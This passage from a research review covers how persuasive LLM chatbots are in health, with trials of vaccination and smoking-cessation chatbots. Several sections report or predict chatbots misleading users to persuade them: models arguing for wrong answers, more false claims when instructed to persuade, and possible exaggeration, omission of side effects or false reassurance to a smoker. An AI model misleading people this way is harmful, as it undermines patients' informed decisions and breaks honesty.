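If a chatbot became less accurate, users might notice its errors and stop listening to it. Jones and colleagues designed their experiments mainly to test this. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four discussions, some participants had an LLM that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the LLM always disagreed with the participant.

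People learned to distrust an LLM that had been wrong only when the researchers told them the right answer after each discussion. In an experiment without that feedback, the fifth discussion was about a question the participant had been unsure about. The LLM won people over in that discussion 90% of the time if it had been right in the first four, and 89% of the time if it had been wrong in all four.

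The next experiment made persuasion harder. The fifth question was now the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the LLM argued for the wrong answer.

| | LLM had been right four times | LLM had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% changed to the wrong answer | 21% changed to the wrong answer |
| Without feedback | 38% changed to the wrong answer | 48% changed to the wrong answer |

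The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance. Participants without feedback had resisted some of the earlier false claims, but they were no warier of the LLM afterward.

The quiz takers in the study by Liu and colleagues did become warier. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with right answers didn't clearly change. These quiz takers may have been more careful because they earned money for right answers, unlike the students in the other experiments. Patients also have a lot at stake, but they rarely get feedback that would reveal an error. A parent who agrees to the HPV vaccine, for example, may never find out whether the chatbot gave the right rate of side effects.

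All the conversations in the study by Jones and colleagues took place in one session, and the experiments without feedback involved only undergraduates at one US university. Users' trust could rise or fall over months of using the same health chatbot. For now, deployers have no good reason to assume that users will catch a chatbot's errors and discount what it says.

### The meta-analysis of politics and health

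The political results are a better guide to health if LLMs persuade in much the same way on both topics. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared LLMs with human persuaders. Overall, the two were about equally persuasive (standardized difference 0.02, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). LLMs did slightly worse relative to humans in politics than in health, but the difference of −0.04 was uncertain (confidence interval −0.20 to 0.12).

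This is very thin evidence that health and politics are alike. Only four of the analysis's 12 estimates were about health, and they came from two studies. In one, people rated how effective short pro-vaccination messages by GPT-3 and by humans seemed. The other compared stories by GPT-4 and by humans. Neither involved a conversation with a chatbot. When the researchers also adjusted for model type and format, LLMs did better in health than in politics by 0.22, but they warn that their statistical model has too many variables for 12 estimates.

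The search also ended in May 2025. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since reported on 18,978 conversations in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Results like these could change the overall average in a new meta-analysis, but settling how politics compares with health would require more health trials. The meta-analysis also didn't measure accuracy, so even a firm finding that LLMs persuade equally well in both fields wouldn't show whether they make the same errors in both.

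### Predictions for health

The experiments with true and false claims suggest that how much accuracy a chatbot loses when it persuades depends on how much true evidence supports what it is promoting. None of them tested a health campaign, so their implications for health are predictions.

Persuasion should reduce accuracy only slightly when many true facts support the advice, as with getting the HPV vaccine or quitting smoking. A model told to persuade can use real evidence, and most of its errors should be in the details. Telling it to be accurate should make it only slightly less persuasive.

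Persuasion should reduce accuracy more where the benefit is small or disputed, as with a booster for a healthy young adult or a statin for someone at low risk. Suppose again that a statin cuts the risk of a heart attack by a quarter. For a man whose ten-year risk is 2 in 100 rather than 8 in 100, that means one fewer heart attack among 200 men like him. Few people would find that a strong reason to take a pill every day. A chatbot that has to persuade him anyway may say only that the drug cuts his risk by a quarter, leave out the side effects, or make something up.

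A statin probably does help this man a little, so recommending one differs from promoting a conspiracy theory. The share of clearly false claims should therefore fall between GPT-4o's 4.5% when arguing against conspiracy theories and its 22.8% when arguing for them. Much of the damage may be exaggeration and omission.

The UK results are a reason to doubt the first prediction. Plenty of facts also support many political positions, yet the information prompt lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 16 points. If models make more errors once they run out of well-known facts, a chatbot that makes 25 claims about the HPV vaccine could become inaccurate too. The prediction is more likely to hold for a chatbot that makes only a few claims.

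An experiment could test the predictions by running the same model with and without an instruction to persuade on all four topics, and checking its answers for omissions as well as false claims. If the instruction lowered accuracy as much for the HPV vaccine and smoking as for the booster and the statin, the idea that the supply of true evidence matters would be wrong. The first prediction would be wrong if accuracy fell by around 16 points for the HPV vaccine, as much as GPT-4o's did in politics, regardless of the results for the other topics. The second prediction would be wrong if the instruction made the chatbot more persuasive about the booster and the statin without making its answers less accurate or complete.

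## Randomized trials of vaccination chatbots

The largest randomized trials of LLM chatbots for vaccination have tested chatbots that promote the HPV vaccine, for which there are many true arguments a chatbot can use. In a Chinese trial, a chatbot increased vaccinations and bookings. In two trials in Western countries, chatbots raised intentions to vaccinate, but not clearly more than a government leaflet did. Trials in Hong Kong tested chatbots for other vaccines, and the results ranged from no clear effect to a very large one.

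### A chatbot for parents in Chinese schools

In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a trial at ten middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province in early 2024. They randomly assigned 180 classes, so parents of girls in the same class were all in the same group. One group could use a chatbot for two weeks, while the other got usual care, which was the existing local promotion of the HPV vaccine. The girls were mostly 12 to 15 years old, and none had received the vaccine or had an appointment for it. The analysis included 2,671 parents.

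The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and retrieved information from a library of Chinese health authorities' material, which public health experts had checked. The library covered safety, effectiveness, common rumors, prices, clinic locations and how to book. Parents could talk to an "expert", who gave detailed answers with references, or to a "nurse", who was warmer. The researchers describe the chatbot as a consultation service, and parents asked it their own questions. Almost 89% of users asked about safety or side effects.

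After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had a daughter who was vaccinated or booked for vaccination, compared with 1.8% in the usual care group. This was the trial's planned primary outcome. Most of the difference came from appointments.

| Outcome after two weeks | Chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual care (1,377 parents) | Parents reached per extra outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 17 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | about 80 |
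| Vaccination booked | 75 (5.8%) | 24 (1.7%) | about 25 |
| Either | 92 (7.1%) | 25 (1.8%) | about 19 |

The last column is 1 divided by the difference between the two rates. For doses, that is 1 ÷ (0.0131 − 0.0007), or about 80 parents for each additional girl vaccinated.

The result for doses is more reliable than the result for bookings, because the researchers checked doses against official vaccination records. They relied on parents' reports for bookings, since the region had no unified appointment system. The parents knew which group they were in, and some in the chatbot group may have falsely reported a booking to please the researchers. Some of the real bookings may also not have led to vaccination. Many parents wanted the vaccine against nine types of HPV, which was in short supply and often meant waiting six months or longer.

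But this estimate rests on only 18 doses. A rough 95% interval runs from about 50 to 165 parents per extra dose, and allowing for similarities among families in the same class would widen it. The figures also leave out 633 parents, about a fifth of each group, whom the researchers couldn't follow up. If none of those parents' daughters got a dose or a booking, the chatbot reached about 23 parents for each extra booking or dose, and about 100 for each extra dose.

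The chatbot didn't make parents more willing to vaccinate. The share who were willing fell slightly in both groups, from 74.3% to 70.9% with the chatbot and from 72.1% to 68.1% without it. This is surprising because the researchers counted every parent who had vaccinated or booked an appointment as strongly willing, which should have favored the chatbot group. Confidence in the vaccine didn't clearly differ between the groups either.

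Willingness was originally one of two primary outcomes. Hou and colleagues made it a secondary outcome in the final protocol, after local health authorities gave them access to vaccination records. They made the change before formal enrollment began but during a pilot study. Under the original plan, the chatbot would have succeeded on one primary outcome and failed on the other.

Parents in the chatbot group learned more about HPV. Their average score on ten true-or-false statements rose from 6.3 to 7.1, while the other group's score barely changed. In the chatbot group, 49.1% of parents also consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the other group. Health professionals may therefore have done some of the persuading, and they had a chance to correct anything the chatbot got wrong.

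Reminders may also explain part of the effect. Coordinators sent parents the chatbot link every four days, and each message also reminded them about the vaccine. The usual care group received no such messages. Brewer and colleagues found that reminders alone can raise vaccination rates, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they may have contributed here. To rule this out, Hou and colleagues would have needed a third group that received a link to an ordinary leaflet on the same schedule.

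### Chatbots against government leaflets

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Pennsylvania, compared chatbots with leaflets in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*. They recruited 1,297 parents online in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Each had a child aged 11 to 17 (12 to 17 in the UK) who was eligible for the HPV vaccine, and either the child hadn't had it or the parent didn't know.

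One group of parents saw no message, and another read a leaflet of about 600 words from their government. The other two groups talked to GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to encourage vaccination. One version used the model's normal style, and the other was more conversational and kept each message to three sentences. Both versions received the parent's main reason for not vaccinating. Parents in the leaflet and chatbot groups had to spend at least three minutes reading or chatting.

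Parents then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year. Their average rating at the start was 27.4. The table gives standardized effects compared with no message, including later results from ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026).

| | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government leaflet | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
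| Default chatbot | 0.48 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Conversational chatbot | 0.33 | 0.11 | no clear effect |

The leaflet raised the rating by 13.48 points at first, and after 45 days the rating was still 5.88 points higher than with no message. Immediately afterward, the default chatbot raised the rating about as much as the leaflet did, while the conversational chatbot raised it by 5.05 points less. The conversational chatbot had a small effect at 15 days, but that result is uncertain because a preliminary analysis of 930 of the parents found no clear effect at that point.

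Neither the leaflet nor the chatbots increased the share of parents who said their child had been vaccinated or who clicked on a link to schedule a vaccination. But the trial was too small to detect a modest effect on uptake. Each group had roughly 325 parents, so a chatbot that raised vaccination by 1.2 percentage points, as in China, would have added about four vaccinated children. The trial is therefore much better evidence that a short chat adds little beyond reading a short leaflet than that both fail to increase vaccination.

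The three-minute minimum made the comparison fair but may have made the leaflet look more effective than it would be in ordinary use. In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026), Sehgal questions whether all hesitant parents would choose to spend three minutes on a government webpage. Parents spent longer with the chatbots than with the leaflets, which suggests that a chatbot can hold attention. But ReachMD notes that fewer parents in the chatbot groups completed the session and the questions that followed it. A trial that offered parents either a chatbot or a leaflet, without requiring them to use it, could show which reaches more of them.

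*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* also found no clear difference between a chatbot and a brochure, in a larger US trial. The 7,368 participants, who joined in October 2025, had unvaccinated children or no children yet, and rated their intention to vaccinate below 75 out of 100. Some talked to GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to persuade them, some read a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the rest talked to the same model about an unrelated topic.

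For sons, the persuasive chatbot raised intentions by 9.73 points more than the unrelated chat did, and the brochure raised them by 8.04 points more. For daughters, the gains were 7.72 and 5.51 points. The chatbot's advantage of about two points over the brochure could easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, it may not come from the conversation itself, because the researchers didn't equalize the time people spent on the chatbot and the brochure.

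The averages may not reflect differences between individuals. The chatbot was more likely than the brochure to produce very large increases, such as those above 30 points. A conversation might help most when someone has a particular worry that a general brochure doesn't address. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, so another trial would have to confirm it.

Dropout is a smaller concern. About 12% of the chatbot group and 14% of the brochure group left after assignment, compared with 5% of the control group, and those who left may have been the hardest to persuade. The results held up when the researchers assumed everyone who left kept their original intention.

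An automated fact check rated only 0.4% of this chatbot's claims as medically inaccurate. That is encouraging for a chatbot instructed to persuade, but the trial had no neutral version for comparison, so it can't show whether those instructions reduced accuracy.

### Other vaccines in Hong Kong

The biggest effect in any of these trials came from a rule-based chatbot, which Wong, Chan and colleagues tested in *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (2025). They recruited adults from Pakistan, India and Nepal at community centers and associations in Hong Kong. Half of the 610 people analyzed got a smartphone app with a chatbot that sent prewritten messages in several languages. The app also helped them find a vaccination center, book an appointment and contact trained research assistants. The other half went on a waiting list.

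Immediately after the program, 57.8% of the chatbot group had received a flu vaccine, compared with 1.3% of the waiting list group. Three months later, the figures were 68.0% and 2.0%. At face value, the program led to one extra flu vaccination for about every two people it reached, compared with one extra HPV dose for about every 80 parents in the Chinese program.

The size of this effect is very uncertain. The researchers estimated that the program multiplied flu vaccination by 44 right after it ended, with an interval from about 8 to 255. They assigned people in clusters, so a local event such as a vaccination drive could have affected many people in the same group. The research assistants probably added little through the app, since they received only 18 questions.

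The same app made little difference to COVID-19 vaccination. After three months, 2.3% of the chatbot group and 0.7% of the other group had been vaccinated, a difference that could be due to chance. Intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine did rise more in the chatbot group at first. One possible reason for the low uptake is that 77% of participants said they had had COVID-19 in the past year, so they may have seen little need for another dose, and help with booking wouldn't change that.

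Li and colleagues tried to change attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines with motivational interviewing. Their 177 participants in Hong Kong had refused the vaccine or had taken it only under pressure, for example from an employer. One group spent about an hour a week for five weeks on online lessons, each followed by a conversation with a chatbot. The comparison group received weekly links to government websites. Both groups answered the same kind of quizzes.

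The program had no clear effect on vaccine hesitancy, its primary outcome. Right after it ended, the chatbot group reported greater readiness to be vaccinated (a standardized difference of 0.52) and more trust in the government's vaccine information (0.54), but these gains are hard to credit to the chatbot because the same group also took the lessons. The researchers say they removed the "30% top outliers" from the outcome data, which makes all the results less reliable. They didn't include vaccination itself among the outcomes.

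Two trials with older adults in Hong Kong had better results, but neither tested whether an LLM helps. Healio's *Chatbot-delivered intervention increases seasonal influenza vaccine uptake in older adults* (2023) describes a flu vaccination program tailored to each person. Wong and colleagues report that 50.5% of its participants were vaccinated, against 35.5% of the comparison group. They also point out that the program mostly sent WhatsApp videos, chosen by how ready the person was to get vaccinated. Participants didn't converse with it by text or speech, so the gain of 15 percentage points is better evidence for well-chosen videos than for conversation.

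The other trial compared two chatbot programs. According to Drug Topics (2025), a "hybrid" chatbot increased vaccination against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, more than a standard chatbot did among people aged 65 and over. This kind of comparison is useful because it tests the features that differ between the chatbots, rather than everything in the program at once, as a comparison with a waiting list does.

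The evidence for LLM chatbots is much weaker for these other vaccines. Wang, Tsang and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT with retrieval for flu vaccination among older adults over three months, but didn't assign people at random (*Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation (SIV-ChatGPT)*). Fudan University has registered a randomized trial among children aged 6 to 59 months, *Vaccine Chatbot for Improving Influenza Vaccination Uptake*, which is listed as not yet enrolling. No randomized trial of an LLM chatbot for measles vaccination seems to have been published.

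### Why the results differ

The trials disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they asked different questions.

| Trial | Comparison group | Time with the chatbot | Attitude or intention | Vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Usual care, no reminders | As much as parents wanted over two weeks | No clear effect | Increased |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Leaflet or no message | At least three minutes | Higher than with no message, but no higher than with the leaflet | No increase |
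| *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* | Brochure or unrelated chat | One conversation | Higher than with the unrelated chat, but not clearly higher than with the brochure | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues | Links to government websites | About an hour a week for five weeks, including lessons | Hesitancy unchanged, readiness higher | Not an outcome |
| Wong and colleagues | Waiting list | About nine sessions of eight minutes | Higher | Flu increased, COVID-19 unclear |

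The results depend a good deal on what the chatbot is compared with. The chatbots that failed to beat a leaflet still raised intentions when compared with no message. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, senior author of the Penn trial, told Penn Engineering that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test." But it is the right test for a health department whose parents currently get nothing. A department that could send a leaflet needs to know whether the chatbot adds enough to justify its cost and the risk of errors, which the Chinese trial can't show.

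The difference in exposure time probably matters less than it seems to. The Chinese parents had two weeks of access, compared with three minutes for the Penn parents, but they typically logged in once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes. Three-quarters of users spent no more than 9.2 minutes with the chatbot in total. The more important difference may be that the Chinese parents could ask questions when it suited them and go back later, perhaps after talking to a doctor, while the Penn parents had one conversation as part of a survey.

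Vaccinations and bookings rose in the Chinese trial without any rise in willingness, while the Penn trial raised intentions but had no detectable effect on vaccination. The parents' starting points may explain this difference. About 73% of the Chinese parents were already willing to vaccinate, so many needed only a prompt, a price or the name of a clinic. The Penn parents rated their chances of vaccinating at 27.4 out of 100 on average, so the chatbot had to change their minds before practical help would help much.

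Parents in the Chinese trial had to pay for the vaccine themselves. The domestic vaccines cost about $48 a dose, and the imported one, which protects against nine types, cost about $183. The cost and the shortage probably explain why half of the chatbot group consulted a professional but only 1.3% had a vaccinated daughter two weeks later. The same chatbot might have led to many more doses if the vaccine had been cheap and in good supply.

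Chatbots might lead to fewer additional vaccinations where vaccines are easier to get. Hou and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where schools routinely give the vaccine at public expense. Most willing parents in such places have already accepted it, and those who remain are more likely to have refused it or to have serious doubts. The Hong Kong app may also have had more opportunity to help because almost half of its participants didn't know where to get a flu or COVID-19 vaccine when the trial began.

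Planned trials could distinguish between some of these explanations. Fudan University's *Evaluation of a Vaccine Chatbot on HPV Vaccine Confidence and Hesitancy* describes a trial of 1,800 Chinese women and girls aged 15 to 26. It will measure both vaccination status and attitudes, but the comparison group gets no chatbot until the trial ends. The entry lists a completion date of May 2026 and no results. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence*, researchers there plan an online trial comparing a chatbot with a CDC pamphlet, and another trial in Baltimore clinics, including pediatricians' offices. The Penn team hopes to test chatbots that also book appointments, send reminders and contact clinicians.

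### Whether more evidence persuades parents

In the UK political experiments, prompts that made a model supply more facts also made it more persuasive. The Penn team found a seemingly opposite result in a preliminary analysis of 449 chatbot conversations about the HPV vaccine. They had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, rate how strongly each sentence used each of 23 persuasion strategies, then combined the strategies into six broader patterns. One pattern ranged from presenting evidence to pointing parents toward trusted experts and other resources. Each unit toward the evidence end was associated with a 2.03-point lower intention to vaccinate.

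This is only a correlation, because nobody assigned parents at random to hear more or less evidence. The chatbot was responding to what each parent said. A parent with stubborn doubts probably asked for more proof, got it, and still ended with a low intention to vaccinate. A parent who was coming around may have heard that a pediatrician could answer any remaining questions. In both cases, the parent's attitude would have shaped the chatbot's replies, not the other way round.

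The researchers adjusted for each parent's intention before the conversation, but this doesn't solve the problem. Two parents who start at 30 out of 100 may differ in how firmly they hold their views, and this difference may appear only once they start talking. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning their prompts at random.

Other results from the Penn trial suggest the opposite. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same conversations for motivational interviewing techniques, each additional step on the scale for sharing knowledge was associated with a 7.83-point increase in vaccination intentions. The government leaflets also scored much higher for evidence than the chatbots (2.07 against 1.12 on a scale that starts at 0) and persuaded parents at least as well. That comparison was randomized, but leaflets and chatbots differ in many other ways. The researchers hadn't systematically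 checked GPT-4o-mini's ratings against human judgments, so all these scores are rough.

The extra facts in the political experiments came with many errors, so whether evidence persuades parents also matters for accuracy. If extra facts don't persuade parents, a health department has no reason to ask its chatbot for 25 claims per conversation and can avoid those errors. If they do, the department will be tempted, like a political campaign, to ask for more facts despite the errors. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign parents to a chatbot that gives many facts or one that gives few, instruct both chatbots in the same way to encourage vaccination, and then fact-check both.

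## Randomized trials of smoking cessation chatbots

Quitting smoking takes months, people can relapse at any time, and unlike a vaccination, it leaves no clinic record. The results of a trial therefore depend heavily on how researchers decide who has quit. Older chatbots have shown modest benefits, often when used alongside human counselors. No large trial seems to have reported yet whether an LLM chatbot helps people quit.

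### How researchers measure quitting

The simplest way to measure whether people have quit smoking is to ask them. Many trials count people as having quit if they say they haven't smoked in the past seven days. Someone who last smoked ten days ago would count, so some trials also ask about the past 30 days or six months.

Researchers can check people's reports that they quit with a breath or saliva test. Smokers breathe out carbon monoxide for roughly a day after their last cigarette. The body also turns nicotine into cotinine, which stays in saliva for several days. People who report quitting and pass a test have "validated" abstinence.

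Quit rates confirmed by tests are usually much lower than self-reported ones. In *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation in Low-Income Adults*, a trial of two smartphone apps, 129 people reported seven days without smoking, but tests confirmed only 60 of these reports. Some of the others were probably still smoking, but people who have quit may also skip the test, and trials then usually count them as smokers. Cotinine tests can also wrongly flag people who use nicotine gum, patches or e-cigarettes, so the protocol for *A Culturally Adapted Smoking Cessation App (IndigeQuit)* does not allow them to be classified as smokers on a cotinine result alone.

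Researchers usually count people they can't reach as smokers, because those who relapse are more likely to stop answering. Leaving them out would make almost any program look better than it is. But counting them as smokers can exaggerate a program's benefit if its users answer more often than the control group.

*Does the addition of a supportive chatbot promote user engagement* (Perski and colleagues, 2019) compared versions of an app called Smoke Free with and without a chatbot, among 57,214 users. After a month, 15.8% of users with the chatbot reported that they had quit, compared with 7.1% of users without it, an odds ratio of 2.44. Among the 6,111 people who answered the survey, the figures were 79.5% and 73.3%, an odds ratio of 1.41. These numbers imply that about 20% of the chatbot group answered, against about 10% of the other group. Some of the extra answers may have come from extra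 quitters, but the chatbot may also just have kept more people using the app and answering the survey, which would inflate the first odds ratio.

### Trials that combined a chatbot with counselors

*Mobile Chat Messaging for Smoking Relapse Prevention* (Luk, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent result, from a trial in Hong Kong. The participants were 590 patients of two quit-smoking services who had smoked daily but had not smoked for the past 3 to 30 days. Everyone received the services' usual treatment. For three months, half also had WhatsApp support from a live counselor and a chatbot, while the comparison group received eight text messages with general advice.

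Six months after joining, 45.9% of the WhatsApp group had validated abstinence, compared with 35.5% of the comparison group (ratio 1.29, confidence interval 1.06 to 1.58). About one extra person stayed off cigarettes for every ten who got the support (rough interval 5 to 39 people). The researchers reached 98% of participants, so missing answers hardly affected the result. Self-reported seven-day abstinence was higher in both groups, at 65.6% and 54.7%, but the gap was about the same.

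The trial can't show how much the chatbot contributed. According to Syfrah (2022), a website that republishes trial registrations, the chatbot offered support when the counselor wasn't available, such as at night. No group had one without the other, so the counselor may have produced all of the benefit. Even so, according to the TrialX description of a later University of Hong Kong trial, "our previous rule-based chatbot effectively prevented smoking relapse."

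An earlier Hong Kong trial by Wang, Lam and colleagues combined even more kinds of help, for people who were less ready to quit. The researchers recruited 664 smokers at outdoor smoking spots, and about half weren't ready to quit within 30 days. Everyone got brief advice, a leaflet with pictures of smoking-related diseases and an offer of referral to a quit-smoking service.

One group also got a week's supply of nicotine patches or gum and 12 weeks of support from human advisers by instant message and from a rule-based chatbot called Quit Buddy. The chatbot gave prewritten answers to questions that smokers had asked advisers in a previous trial. The comparison group received text messages about healthy living.

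After six months, 3.9% of the first group and 3.0% of the comparison group were confirmed abstinent. The odds ratio was 1.31, with an interval from 0.57 to 3.04, so the program could have tripled the odds of quitting or cut them by almost half. After a year, the rates were 5.4% and 4.5%. The researchers had expected about 9% of the comparison group to quit. Because so few people did, the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit.

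By six months, the program had led more people to try quitting (47.0%, compared with 38.0% of the comparison group), but after a year the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. In the team's previous trial, messages from advisers without a chatbot had increased validated abstinence compared with brief advice alone (odds ratio 1.68, interval 1.03 to 2.74). The two trials' intervals overlap widely, so the difference between them doesn't show that the chatbot made the support less effective.

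The Spanish trial reported in *Effectiveness of a Conversational Chatbot (Dejal@bot) for the Adult Population* is a better test of a chatbot used without extra counselors. Doctors and nurses at 34 health centers in Madrid recruited smokers who had accepted help to quit. Half got the centers' usual care and half got the chatbot, both based on the same clinical guideline. The odds of validated abstinence after six months were 1.52 times as high with the chatbot, but the confidence interval ran from 1.00 to 2.31, and fewer than half of the participants stayed in the trial to the end.

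### How chatbots compare with text messages and counselors

*AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot* summarizes two reviews of conversational programs, which include chatbots and animated counselors. One covered 13 studies and found an odds ratio of 1.66 for quitting. The other pooled five randomized trials and found that 1.29 times as many people were abstinent after six months, with an interval from 1.13 to 1.46. Nearly all of the second review's 58,796 participants probably came from the Smoke Free study, though it followed people for only a month.

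Text messaging programs have a higher estimated effect than chatbots. A Cochrane review of 13 trials found that they raised quit rates to 1.54 times those of people who got minimal support, with a confidence interval from 1.19 to 2.00. If 10 in 100 smokers would quit with minimal support, about 15 would quit at that ratio, compared with about 13 at the chatbot review's ratio. The intervals overlap and the comparison groups differed, so this doesn't show that text messages work better. But it gives a health service no reason to replace a working text message program with a chatbot.

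The closest comparison with human counselors in these trials comes from Hong Kong, where advisers wrote to smokers by instant message and the odds ratio for quitting was 1.68. At the same starting rate, about 16 in 100 smokers would quit. Quit rates also tend to be higher with more counseling sessions, according to US guidelines cited in *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (Abroms, Wysota and colleagues, 2025). A chatbot could offer many more sessions than a clinic can, but trials would need to compare chatbots with counselors directly to show whether their sessions help as much.

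### QuitBot and BeFreeBot

The reviews mostly cover chatbots from before ChatGPT. QuitBot also predates ChatGPT, but its developers later added an LLM. *Conversational Chatbot for Cigarette Smoking Cessation* (2024) describes how Jonathan Bricker of the Fred Hutch Cancer Center and colleagues spent four years developing it. They analyzed 63 hours of transcripts from existing programs, asked smokers what they needed, and wrote 42 days of conversations lasting two to three minutes each. The conversations help users set a quit date, choose a medication, cope with triggers and recover from a relapse.

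The team first compared QuitBot with SmokefreeTXT, a text message program from the US National Cancer Institute, in a small randomized trial. Among people who viewed all 42 days of content, 39 of 62 QuitBot users (63%) reported 30 days without smoking at the three-month follow-up, compared with 45 of 117 SmokefreeTXT users (38.5%). This is weak evidence despite the randomization, because people who finish a six-week program may be the ones who would have quit anyway, and different kinds of people may have finished each program.

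The result also doesn't reflect the LLM, which the team added after this trial because users were frustrated that QuitBot couldn't answer their questions. The researchers built a library of 11,000 questions and answers. When a user's question matches one in the library, the program gives the prepared answer. Other questions go to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that the researchers trained on the library.

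The full trial assigned 1,647 people to QuitBot or SmokefreeTXT. Its main outcome is 30 days of abstinence, confirmed by a saliva test, a year after people joined (Syfrah, 2020). ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *An Innovative Conversational Agent (Quitbot) for Smoking Cessation* lists the trial as completed, but no results seem to have been published. When they appear, they will be the best evidence on whether a chatbot helps more people quit than text messages do. The trial began in July 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so readers will need to know which version of QuitBot each participant used.

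BeFreeBot used an LLM from the start. Abroms and colleagues gave GPT-4o three documents on quitting, including the US treatment guidelines, and told it to act as an empathetic counselor, ask follow-up questions and keep each reply under 50 words. They added it to BeFree, a program that sends one or two automated texts a day. In early 2025, they tested it for four weeks with 23 smokers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

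Of the 23 participants, 16 (70%) texted the chatbot at least once, even though they had to use a different phone number from the one that sent the daily texts. The average was 14.5 texts per person, but use varied so widely that a few people probably sent most of them. After four weeks, seven participants (30%) reported not having smoked for a week. The four who didn't answer were counted as smokers. There was no comparison group, so it is unknown how many of the seven would have quit with the daily texts alone.

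Syfrah (2025) lists a randomized follow-up that compares text messages with and without the chatbot. That design can isolate what the chatbot adds, but the main outcome is the self-reported number of consecutive days without smoking during one month. The trial was due to finish in January 2026, and no results seem to be available.

### LLM trials in progress

The University of Hong Kong is running a larger trial through "Quit to Win", a contest for smokers. Tundra Space's *Real-time Smoking Cessation Instant Messaging Support* describes the trial, which began in June 2025 and involves 1,094 adults. All participants get brief advice and help booking a quit-smoking service, and one group also gets 12 weeks of WhatsApp support from a chatbot based on GPT-4o or a newer model. The researchers will check abstinence with biochemical tests. Because only one group gets the chatbot and no counselor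 shares the WhatsApp chat, the trial can measure the chatbot's own effect. It is due to end in June 2027 and doesn't seem to have reported results.

The university planned another trial, with 998 smokers, to start in June 2026. In Tundra Space's *Promoting Smoking Cessation in the Community Via "Quit to Win" Contest 2026*, the comparison group gets 12 weeks of WhatsApp support from a trained counselor instead. This non-inferiority trial tests whether the chatbot is worse than the counselor by more than a margin chosen in advance. If few people quit in either group, the chatbot could pass because neither kind of support did much. The 2025 trial should help rule that out, since it compares a chatbot against no added WhatsApp support.

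ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Powered Chatbot vs Human Counselors in Smoking Cessation* lists a smaller trial in Zhuhai, in mainland China, whose three groups include one for a chatbot and one for human counselors. Hong Kong's Department of Health launched an AI service for personalized quit-smoking counseling in May 2026 without waiting for the results of these trials, according to TVB News' *Hong Kong introduces AI-powered counselling to push down smoking rates* (2026).

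### Supporting a decision and changing one

Most of these programs support a decision that the smoker has already made, whereas the parents in the vaccine trials were still hesitant. The full QuitBot trial admitted only people who wanted to quit within 30 days. The Madrid patients had accepted help, and the participants in the trial by Luk and colleagues had already stopped smoking. Abroms and colleagues didn't require any interest in quitting, but participants had to set a quit date within a week.

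*Instant messaging-delivered brief motivational interviewing for noncommunicable disease patients* tested counseling by instant message, not a chatbot, on smokers with chronic diseases who did not intend to quit. After three months, 30.8% of the counseled group intended to quit, compared with 18.9% of the others. By 12 months the gap had shrunk and could have been due to chance.

| Trial | Participants at the start | Validated abstinence at six months, program against comparison |
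|---|---|---|
| Luk and colleagues | Had quit 3 to 30 days earlier | 45.9% against 35.5% |
| Wang, Lam and colleagues | Smoked daily, and about half weren't ready to quit within 30 days | 3.9% against 3.0% |
| *Instant messaging-delivered brief motivational interviewing for noncommunicable disease patients* | Smoked and had no intention to quit | 4.7% against 1.4% |

The first trial's high quit rates mostly reflect who joined it, since more than a third of the comparison group also stayed off cigarettes. In the last trial, the validated quit rate was more than three times as high in the counseled group, but only 22 people across both groups had quit. Self-reported quitting didn't clearly differ between the groups, so the counseled quitters may have been more willing to take the validation test.

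A chatbot that supports a decision the user has already made should have less reason to overstate the facts. A man who stopped smoking last week may need something to do with his hands after dinner, or a plan for Friday, when his friends will offer him a cigarette, but he doesn't need 25 claims about lung cancer. The chatbot for the 2026 Hong Kong trial relies partly on regular check-ins and personalization to keep people engaged, and neither requires a medical claim.

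A chatbot might still mislead the man to help him quit. If he asks on a bad night whether his cravings will be gone by next week, "yes" might get him through the night, but cravings often last several weeks and can come back later. A chatbot might also exaggerate his chances of success, or play down a medication's side effects to keep him taking it. He would learn the truth about the cravings for himself, but probably not about his chances of success.

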